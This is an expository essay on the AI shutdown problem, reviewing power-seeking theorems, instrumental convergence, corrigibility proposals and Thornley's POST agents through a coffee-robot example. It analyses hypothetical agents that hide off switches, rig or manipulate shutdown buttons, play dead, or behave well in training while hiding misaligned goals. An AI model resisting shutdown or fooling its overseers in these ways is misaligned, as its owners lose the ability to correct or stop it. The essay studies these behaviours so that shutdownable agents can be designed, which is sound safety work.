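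People who want to control a language agent therefore need to control both the text and the way the model interprets it. If the agent or a stranger can rewrite the goals in the file, the owner's version may not last. The language model also has dispositions from its training. These can vary with the task, as Trhlik and colleagues found, so the same line of text may lead to different choices in different jobs. A readable plan helps only if the agent follows it. Still, an owner can change the instruction without retraining anything, which makes one part of the problem easier.

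### More or less of an agent

So it isn't very useful to ask whether a system is or isn't the kind of agent the model describes. Ngo's earlier work on goal-directed agency lists six abilities, each a matter of degree. The coffee robot can illustrate all six.

| Ability | A robot with a lot of it | A robot with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Knows that it is part of the house and affects what happens there | Leaves itself off its map |
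| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Considers only its usual routine |
| Consequentialism | Chooses the plan with the best expected results | Copies whatever its owner does |
| Scale | Weighs effects on distant places and future months | Weighs only this morning's cup |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards one plan | Has parts that pull in different directions |
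| Flexibility | Changes its plan when a door is locked | Keeps pushing at the door |

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Ngo doesn't claim the list is complete, but it is more informative than a single score. A system that answers scientific questions brilliantly might do no planning, and we could then infer very little from its intelligence about whether it would make long-term plans to avoid its operators.

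Scale is easy to overlook because it concerns how an agent understands its goal as well as what the goal is. Suppose someone wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by 1% by ordering ten. Most people wouldn't order ten, and saving money isn't the only reason. They are trying to get a coffee, and it doesn't occur to them to maximise the probability of getting one. Ngo thinks AI systems could have goals limited in the same way. A utility function that gives 1 to coffee and 0 to everything else leaves out that limit, so a robot that maximised it would order ten coffees if they cost it nothing.

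The abilities a system acquires will depend on how people train it. Ngo argues that they don't come automatically with intelligence, and that a system trained mainly to answer questions might never develop most of them. Training in complicated environments, especially against competitors, would reward long plans and quick adaptation. Customers would reward them too, because an assistant that can work out how to finish a job is worth more than one that needs instructions at every step. Developers of language agents are already building for such customers. Commercial demand may therefore do more than any money pump to produce systems that fit the model, and developers can decide how far to meet that demand.

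## Does having goals give an agent reason to resist control?

The coffee robot hid its off switch because we made being off worth less to it than running. Omohundro and Bostrom think almost any goal would give a machine the same reason to avoid shutdown, since it will get more done if it keeps running. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means serve a wide range of final goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith considers a broader version, in which agents that plan strategically have incentives by default to gain and keep many kinds of power, because power helps them pursue their objectives.

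### The steps of the argument

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument about shutdown into steps. With its background assumption written out as step 1, it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with a final goal takes the actions it expects to serve that goal.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation.
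3. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to try to stay in operation.
4. Shutdown would end its operation, so such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

The preference-and-outcome model supplies only step 1. Step 2 is a plausible claim about goals and the world. Thorstad mainly objects to the move from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 is about one goal at a time, but step 3 is a prediction about what a whole agent will do, and an agent may have many goals.

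The coffee robot stood to gain 2.8 by hiding its switch. Suppose it also cares about not defying its owner, and counts hiding the switch as a loss of 5. It now does better by leaving the switch alone. Staying on still helps it deliver coffee, so step 2 is true of this robot, but step 3 is false. Thorstad gives a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

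He argues that getting to step 3 requires a stronger version of step 2, in which staying in operation serves a wide range of whole *sets* of goals. We also need to say how an agent weighs its goals when they conflict.

A defender could reply that a utility function already combines everything an agent cares about, so an agent has only one goal. That is a fair use of the word "goal", but it makes step 2 harder to establish, because step 2 would then have to hold for most complete utility functions. Some of these heavily penalize defying people, so the defender would need a reason to think that such functions are rare, or that AI systems are unlikely to have them.

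### Why staying on seldom hurts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends something close to the stronger version of step 2. He considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are unknown, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He represents this ignorance by drawing its utility function at random, so that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes always gives an equally likely function.

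On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Survival usually counts as power in this sense:

1. An agent that is off can do nothing, so it gets a single lottery, consisting of whatever happens without it.
2. An agent that is on can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others by acting.
3. The best lottery available to it while it is on is therefore at least as good, by its own standards, as the one it gets when it is off. For some utility functions it is better.
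4. So an agent with random goals is more likely to choose staying on than being off.

A stronger result often holds. If staying on lets the agent make any outcome somewhat more likely at the expense of any other, compared with the "off" lottery, then an agent with any preferences at all will choose to stay on.

Tarsney admits that the second step idealises slightly, but it may idealise much more in disputes over control. If the robot stays on after its owner has asked it to stop, she may call the manufacturer, or give up on robots and sell it for parts. Staying on and doing nothing then leads to different results from being off, and the robot may prefer being off. The argument works best when nobody minds whether the agent is running, but nobody needs to control the agent in those cases.

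### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) earlier proved theorems about how many goals favour staying switched on, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Their shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so all that matters is where the agent ends up.

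Suppose the robot can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, where it can choose to stay forever in the kitchen, the study or the garden. We don't know how much it values any of these four end states, so we draw their values independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the robot goes to the junction.

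We can see why without using probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 1, 3, 6 and 8, to the four states, and shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them. If we swap the values of shutdown and the kitchen in one of those 6, the robot heads for the kitchen instead. We could also swap shutdown's value with that of the study or the garden, so each assignment that favours shutdown corresponds to three that favour the junction.

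Turner and colleagues use such shuffles to define "most". Roughly, a claim holds for most reward functions if, for any starting function, at least as many of its shuffled versions support the claim as oppose it. They prove that, for most reward functions in this sense, the best policy avoids any given end state, including shutdown. Their examples include Pac-Man, where dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), counts several swaps at once, as we just did. In one small environment, this raises the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters.

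The word "power" in these titles also comes from the theorems. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent can do from that state, averaged over the rewards it might have. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average. The junction is worth 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values. The robot therefore "seeks power" in this sense when it goes to the junction, even if its only goal is to sit in the garden.

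### Dividing the outcomes differently

Suppose the robot doesn't distinguish between the three rooms, so we merge them into one end state called "on". We now draw two values instead of four, and shutdown is best in 1 case in 2, although the building and the robot's possible movements haven't changed. This result is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the count tilts against shutdown only if there are at least three end states.

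We can also divide shutdown into many states. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With nine dream states and the three original rooms, a dream state is best in 9 of 12 cases.

| How we divide the outcomes | End states if it shuts down | End states if it goes to the junction | Shutting down is best in |
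|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate rooms | 1 | 3 | 1 case in 4 |
| Rooms merged into "on" | 1 | 1 | 1 case in 2 |
| Shutdown divided into nine dreams | 9 | 3 | 3 cases in 4 |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorem to predict resistance. A sophisticated agent might see that all the dreams are much the same and value them alike, but then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, as the original argument did. Or the agent might be drawn to Dreamland, in which case its designers could make it safe by adding Dreamland to its options.

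The first answer seems right, and it applies to the rooms too. Whether they count as one outcome or three depends on what the robot cares about. If it mainly values being on, its values for the kitchen, the study and the garden will rise and fall together, and the share of cases in which shutdown is best will be close to a half. Ngo's objection about the two pineapple pizzas was similar, because someone had to decide which differences between them mattered, and that decision is an input to the theorem.

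### Which goals are likely

Counting reward functions predicts behaviour only if the functions are about equally likely to occur. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

Thorstad thinks this is a serious gap. His example is an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of swapping the true moral values among these four acts would rank something other than helping highest, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her.

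Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Russell's work gives this some support, because the objectives people write down tend to leave things out. The theorem doesn't show that it is hard. In the example with four states, the owner can make shutdown the best outcome by giving it a value of 9. The robot would then shut down immediately and never make coffee, and Thornley's theorems concern the difficulty of avoiding both this and resistance to shutdown. The count does show that designers who ignore shutdown can't rely on luck to produce a goal that favours it.

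### Taking other people's resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier formal model in 2015, about resources rather than shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent divides the universe into regions, assigns a utility to the state of each, and moves resources between them to maximize total utility. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If it does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ by at most *c* in utility, it will still take resources from the region when doing so lets it gain more than *c* elsewhere.

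One illustration represents each region as a row of bits. The agent can permanently scramble an intact bit to get one unit of energy, then use that energy to restore a spent bit in another region. Suppose it values each intact bit at 2 in the region where people live and at 5 elsewhere. It then gains 3 each time it scrambles a bit in the people's region to restore one elsewhere. If the two values are swapped, it gains by restoring bits in the people's region instead.

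The conclusion that people lose out therefore depends on the weights, and the model doesn't cover where they come from. Thorstad points out that designers would presumably give the human region a high weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the claim that human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. If true, this would be a good reason for concern, but it is a separate claim about how people build such agents, and the theorems don't support it.

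### Goals that fit the training

Developers train a system until it behaves well and hope that it has learned the right goal, rather than picking its goal at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the counting argument to this case.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that several goals may fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit everything the agent did in training. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training its training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random.

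The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where none of the states it can reach occurred in training. Future rewards count for less the further away they are. Shutdown gives its reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly and collect a reward each time. Suppose a robot can shut down or stay at a charging dock forever, and that each reward is worth 90% of the same reward one step earlier. Staying at the dock forever is then worth ten times the reward for a single step there.

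| Learned goal | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step at the dock | Value of staying at the dock | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 1 | 10 | Shuts down |
| After the swap | 1 | 20 | 200 | Stays on |

The robot encountered neither state in training, so swapping their rewards doesn't change how well the goal fits. If the first goal is in the set, so is the second. Swapping the rewards of a goal that favours staying on doesn't always produce one that favours shutdown. For example, a goal that gives 3 for shutdown and 2 per step at the dock favours the dock before and after the swap. If there are *n* suitable places to stay, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* different counterparts that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour staying on. For three places, this is again three quarters.

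Some of this depends on a less obvious assumption, that no reward is negative. Suppose shutdown is worth −5 and each step at the dock is worth −1. Staying at the dock forever is worth −10, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth −1 and staying is worth −50, so the robot still shuts down. A designer could produce goals like these by giving the robot a negative reward for every step it runs. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work on an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where they are zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

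### Are all those goals equally likely?

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that training also affects behaviour in new situations. A person who comes across someone else's unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. They will probably walk away, because they have learned what theft is and that it is wrong. If all goals consistent with past experience were equally likely, their chance of walking away would be at most a half, and would fall with each additional thing they could do with the snake.

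Thorstad argues that current AI systems are more like people than like the agent in the theorem. They learn general features of situations, such as what counts as stealing, and apply them to cases they haven't seen. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many settings will probably honour one in a new setting.

This is a strong objection to *n*/(*n* + 1). Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions. But the swap shows that behaviour in training doesn't logically determine what an agent will do elsewhere. Something else has to favour the goal people wanted, and Thorstad thinks learned concepts do this. In the CoinRun case they didn't, although that agent was very simple. He makes a similar point about an agent that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. He doubts a system trained on most of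 human knowledge would make such a mistake.

Part of his evidence is weaker. Using a scenario from Russell, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it understands what is wrong with the plan. But Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences models express in answers needn't motivate them in their work, and according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand morality perfectly without caring about it.

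*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that training could also favour the wrong goals. A system with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. The high rewards it then received would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. Such a system could also answer Thorstad's question about cancer correctly. The argument is about what could happen, and it applies only to a system that already has misaligned goals and knows that people are supervising it. Still, if the argument is right, even extensive good behaviour in training is limited evidence about what an agent would do unsupervised.

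How far good behaviour carries over also depends on how new the situation is. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't reach any state it met in training. Gunter and colleagues study small changes instead. Suppose that in one setting every near-optimal policy shuts down within *N* steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, policies that are even closer to optimal will do so within *N* + 1 steps, unless the change creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, such as a sleep mode from which a robot can wake itself. An agent that enters such a state is "playing dead", and an arbitrarily small change can make this possible. Their proof also requires us to know which reward function the agent is optimising, which we often don't know for trained systems.

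### From staying on to taking power

Even if most agents would avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would try to take power from people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that if we assume little about how people design an agent, only a few means are convergent. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists these as keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that taking power from people might close off options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with.

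He also suspects that some claims about power are true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then of course power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his own basic results are elementary but thinks they are still informative, since they also imply that an agent may pay a cost or run a risk to gain power. He has his own reservations about how much they predict. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, coffee, tea and mud, and the robot can press one of two buttons:

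- The red button lets it rule out one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two.
- The blue button lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. The red button gives it coffee or tea, with a 1/2 chance of each. The blue button gives it a 3/5 chance of coffee but a 1/5 chance of mud. A robot that likes coffee and tea equally and hates mud should press the red button, while a robot that cares only about coffee should press the blue one. So we can't say which button gives more power without knowing something about the robot's goals. Tarsney proves more generally that no ranking of all possible positions by power can always tell us which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

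An agent can also gain power without taking it from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way. An owner who wants the robot off and a robot that wants to stay on have this kind of conflict, so the robot can gain power over shutdown only if the owner loses some.

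Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which he argues needs much stronger premises than the claim that they would avoid shutdown. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but to cause a catastrophe deliberately it would have to care very little about people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed them. He is right that the gap between the two claims is large. However, a robot that hides its off switch for the sake of one cup of coffee has already escaped its owner's control, in the sense that she can no longer override its actions, and a small misjudgement of her wishes could be enough to make it do this.

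Other philosophers have criticised the argument. Thorstad mentions Nate Sharadin and a paper by Southan and colleagues, and Tarsney describes Sharadin as sceptical of instrumental-convergence arguments in general.

### When the reason is strong enough to act on

Resisting shutdown normally has some downside for an agent and may fail, but the counting arguments usually assume that the agent can stay on with no downside. Tarsney says that the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent with unknown goals would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves this for later work, but the example of the robot at the fork can give a rough idea of the answer.

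Suppose that shutdown and the three rooms have independent values to the robot, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner is about to shut the robot down. If the robot resists, it loses value *c* whether or not it succeeds. With probability *q* it succeeds and goes to its favourite room, and otherwise it shuts down. Resisting is worthwhile if *q* times the value of the favourite room minus the value of shutdown, *q*(favourite room − shutdown), is greater than *c*. If *d* = *c*/*q* is at most 1, the probability of this is 3/4 − *d* + *d*⁴/4.

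| Cost of resisting | Chance of success | Share of goals for which resisting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above zero | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% |

If a robot loses nothing by trying to resist, its chance of success doesn't affect whether it has reason to try. If trying has a downside, people can reduce the share of possible goals that give the robot reason to resist by making resistance harder or the downside worse. They can do this without knowing the robot's goals. The downside could also come from the robot's own preferences, if it dislikes defying its owner.

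A more capable agent would have more to gain. With 99 rooms instead of 3, the share in the fourth row rises from 27% to about 49%, because the best of 99 rooms is almost certain to be excellent. Tarsney makes the same point about what he calls near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find it tempting, unless they already expected to do well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. But he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world where many agents keep each other in check and seeking power is risky.

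These percentages aren't forecasts about real machines, because nobody will draw a machine's values at random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real goals will be anything like random. Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power for its own sake. If we knew nothing about an agent, he suggests, we should think it as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it, and seeking power would still be more likely overall. But developers can train for the aversion, and customers have good reason to want it. An agent has a reason to resist its owner if it expects to get more of what it wants by staying on, after allowing for the drawbacks of resisting and the chance of failure. To predict that it *will* resist, we also need to know how much weight its training gave to doing what its owner asks.

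## Can a useful agent be indifferent to being shut down?

The coffee robot would have no reason to hide its off switch if it didn't care whether it was shut down. But to be useful, it must still care about making coffee, and it is surprisingly hard to design an agent that cares about its work but not about staying on to do it. Researchers call this the shutdown problem.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarises it, they wanted an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. Thornley uses a narrower version, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses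 its shutdown button, must not try to cause or prevent the press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. He includes competence because developers who can't build an agent that is both useful and shutdownable may choose to build one that is only useful.

### A correcting term

Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the robot's utility function that always makes up the difference between the value of running and the value of shutdown. If the robot values running at 10 and shutdown at 4, the term adds 6 to shutdown. Both are then worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by hiding its switch or pressing it. The term has to vary with circumstances. If a new coffee machine raises the value of running to 12, a fixed bonus of 6 gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown again, while a fixed bonus of 9 gives it a reason to press its own switch.

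But as Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, an agent with this correction behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. So it has no reason to keep the switch working. If a wire in the switch comes loose, the robot gains nothing by spending a minute to fix it.

A robot with this correction also plans badly. Suppose it can serve an ordinary cup of coffee now, worth 5, or spend the morning roasting beans for a better cup this afternoon, worth 12. Its owner will turn it off at noon with probability 0.9. If being off is worth 0 and there is no correction, roasting has an expected value of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the robot serves the ordinary cup. The correction makes being shut down after roasting worth as much as serving the better cup, so roasting is worth 12 whether or not the owner turns the robot off. The robot therefore roasts the beans, and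 its owner gets no coffee with probability 0.9.

Soares and his co-authors found another failure, which they called managing the news. Suppose the milk is sour on half of all mornings, which makes running worth 0 instead of 10. If someone presses the button, the correcting term gives the robot whatever it would expect to get if nobody did, which is normally 5. But the robot can arrange in advance for someone to press the button on every sour morning. Nobody then presses it on the good mornings, so what the robot expects if nobody presses rises to 10, and the correction rises with it. This gives the robot a reason to rig the button, which it was supposed to leave alone.

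### When an agent will interfere with its button

Rather than propose another utility function, Thornley asks which agents would interfere with a shutdown button at all. He proves three theorems about this. In the setting for his First Theorem, the agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. Its choice changes only the probability of a press and uses up nothing else. Suppose the robot values running at 10 and believes that the three actions make a press 10%, 50% and 90% likely:

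| Action | Probability of a press | Expected value if shutdown is worth 4 | Expected value if shutdown is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

The robot prevents the button press if shutdown is worth 4 to it and causes the press if shutdown is worth 12. It might leave the button alone only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and even then it has no preference for doing so.

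The theorem extends this to agents that have no utility function. It shows that an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The agent has to meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available (Option Set Independence).
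- It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to compare its present actions (Backward Induction).
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to affect the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).
- If it is indifferent between two things, moving probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to it (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
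- Its preferences are transitive (Transitivity).
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance (Better Chances).

The proof works like this for an agent that prefers running:

1. The agent doesn't care whether it tried to affect the button. So running is equally good whichever action it took, and so is shutdown.
2. Looking ahead one step, the agent therefore treats its three actions as different mixtures of the same two things, running and shutdown.
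3. Preventing a press gives the highest chance of running, so by Better Chances the agent prefers it to the other two actions.
4. An agent never takes an action when it prefers another, so it prevents the press.

### Only six ties

The First Theorem wouldn't matter much if agents rarely had a preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent that meets all three conditions has no preference between two lotteries, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one, and any worsening makes it prefer the other.

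Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short history or a long one, and find between 0 and 5 facts in either. That makes six short histories, six long ones and 36 pairs with one of each. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between histories of the same length.

For each short history, the agent can lack a preference between it and at most one long history. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short history with 3 facts and a long one with 3, and none between that same short history and a long one with 4. By Completeness, it is indifferent in both cases. By Transitivity, it must then be indifferent between finding 3 and 4 facts in a long history, which contradicts its preference for more facts. So the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

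Thornley says the example is unduly precise, since a useful agent needn't have exactly these preferences. The figure of 30 also doesn't measure how often an agent would resist shutdown. An agent that cares only about the total number of facts prefers the long history in 15 pairs and the short history in the other 15. But if it has already found 3 facts, it won't lose them by staying on, so it compares a short history with 3 facts to long ones with 3, 4 or 5. Staying on is then never worse and usually better.

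### What a patient agent will give up

The Third Theorem shows why an agent may interfere with the shutdown button even though doing so normally takes time and energy that it could have spent on its goals. Thornley assumes that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step. He keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds Pareto Indifference, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two histories if they have the same numbers at every step and someone presses the button at the same time in both.

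The last condition is that the agent is at least minimally patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now to get more later. An agent that never did this would be of little use, because a single time step may be very short.

Suppose the fact-finder could discover 50 facts at the first step, after which someone would press its shutdown button. It could instead spend the first step disabling the button, discovering nothing, and then discover 101 facts at the second step.

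1. A reasonably patient agent prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by 0.
2. Suppose it is indifferent between finding 50 facts and shutting down at once, and finding 50 facts, finding nothing for one more step and then shutting down.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown.

So the agent will give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. The most it will give up depends on how patient it is. If it values a fact at the second step as much as one at the first, it will give up as many as 101 facts. If it values the later fact half as much, the limit is about 50, and if it values it a tenth as much, the limit is about 10.

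If an agent's preferences are complete, then at any given point it prefers continuing to shutting down, prefers shutting down, or is exactly indifferent. An agent that prefers continuing will make some earlier sacrifice to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutting down will make some earlier sacrifice to get it pressed. An indifferent agent has reason to do either, depending on the situation, because a small improvement in its future makes continuing better and a small deterioration makes shutdown better.

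Developers could make an agent impatient, but that would make it less useful. Thornley thinks this approach depends on whether people can make interfering with the shutdown button require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. The theorem doesn't settle that, because it concerns how much the agent would sacrifice, not how much disabling a particular button would require.

### Which conditions the bare model supplies

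The bare preference-and-outcome model assumes that the agent has beliefs and preferences, and that it never takes an action when it prefers another. The theorems assume much more. An agent that maximises expected utility automatically meets the theorems' conditions on how its preferences fit together, including Transitivity, Completeness and Better Chances. But the model allows preferential gaps, and money-pump arguments don't clearly rule them out.

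Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is a different kind of condition because it concerns what the agent cares about. An agent that ranks only final states meets it automatically if its attempts to manipulate the button don't affect those states. But an agent that ranks whole histories can dislike having interfered with the button without violating any coherence condition.

Thornley considers training an agent to dislike manipulating the shutdown button. Developers could put the agent in situations where it can block someone's access to the button, and reward it for not doing so. He worries that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation it met in training. A capable agent could also talk people out of pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy button, or get other agents to block the real one. There seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating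 the button.

The robot's dislike of interfering might also be too weak. If running is worth 10 and shutdown 4, the robot gains 9.4 − 7 = 2.4 by preventing a press, so a dislike of 3 is enough to make it leave the button alone. But if it finds an opportunity that makes running worth 20, it gains 0.4 × (20 − 4) = 6.4 by preventing the press. That is more than 3, so it interferes.

These are reasons to doubt that training would reliably produce an aversion to interference, and they don't follow from the theorems. An agent with a strong and general enough aversion would be shutdownable and could still have complete preferences.

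### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out people's ability to make requests, which he considers important. When his dog picks up something foul on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once he tells it to drop it, it prefers to drop it and does. A robot might likewise prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to shut down when asked.

A request gives the robot information, because its owner presumably had a reason to make it. Suppose the robot concludes from the request that running carries a 10% chance of starting a fire, which it values at −100. Running is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and shutdown is still worth 4. The expected value is −0.5 for preventing a press, 1.5 for leaving the button alone, and 3.5 for causing a press. The robot still meets all six conditions of the First Theorem, but it now wants the button pressed.

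The owner's request to stop also becomes part of the robot's history. If the robot cares about respecting people's wishes, then among histories in which its owner asks it to stop, it can prefer one in which it stops over one in which it interferes. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even if it doesn't object to touching the button when nobody has asked it to stop.

Unlike Thornley, Thorstad asks whether agents would shut down on request when they would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He also drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, since encouraging one might be good in that situation.

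His argument depends on what the robot cares about. If it cares only about coffee and its owner asks it to stop because the baby is asleep, the request contains no information relevant to what it cares about. Thorstad acknowledges that Thornley's conclusion could be defended by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but says this assumption needs its own defence. Thornley's evidence that agents won't always do what we want is too weak to support it, because an agent can disobey often without being a threat, as Thorstad's dog does.

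This seems a good reply to the claim that agents will ignore emphatic warnings of a catastrophe. It is weaker for everyday overrides, where the robot may only slightly undervalue the owner's reason. Thornley's later paper also leaves room for agreement. He describes training agents to do what people want as the first line of defence, and training them not to resist shutdown as the second. Both might fail, so he wants a third that doesn't depend on teaching the agent anything as complicated as human preferences.

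### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley proposes dropping Completeness. The agent would have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. A history's length is the number of steps before shutdown. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A coffee robot that satisfies POST prefers three cups to two if it shuts down at noon in both cases, but has no preference between two cups with shutdown at noon and three cups, or three hundred, with shutdown at six.

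Here "preference" means only a pattern of choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when those are its only options, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference between different lengths of time before shutdown need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. If it is competent, it never gives any possible length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, with different probabilities, and the agent can still prefer one to the other.

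To work out which it prefers, Thornley adds a condition that he illustrates with an ice-cream shop. You are about to get a free ice cream, and a spinning wheel will determine the flavour. You have no preference among the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar. You would surely refuse, because you don't prefer that flavour to the others.

A POST agent is in the same position with respect to lengths. It lacks a preference between shutting down sooner and later, so it won't accept a loss to make either more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality. One of his examples goes like this, with cups of coffee in place of his paperclips:

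| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cups if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Cups if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected cups | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown takes time that the robot could have used to make one more cup of coffee. A robot that maximises expected cups resists anyway, because resisting makes a late shutdown much more likely. A neutral robot compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more cup whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. It would do this even if it cared only about coffee, whether or not its owner had given it sensible goals.

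Neutrality alone doesn't determine what an agent chooses when one option is better for one length of time before shutdown and worse for another. Thornley derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up the utility it would get at each possible length and ignores how likely its own actions make each length. Such an agent can invest. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Across the two lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second. Designers can give unlikely lengths less weight when they set the utility scale for each length. The agent then behaves much like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

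An agent of this kind has complete preferences among the lotteries it would actually face. Its preferences are incomplete when it chooses between histories of definite and different lengths, and developers would train it using such choices.

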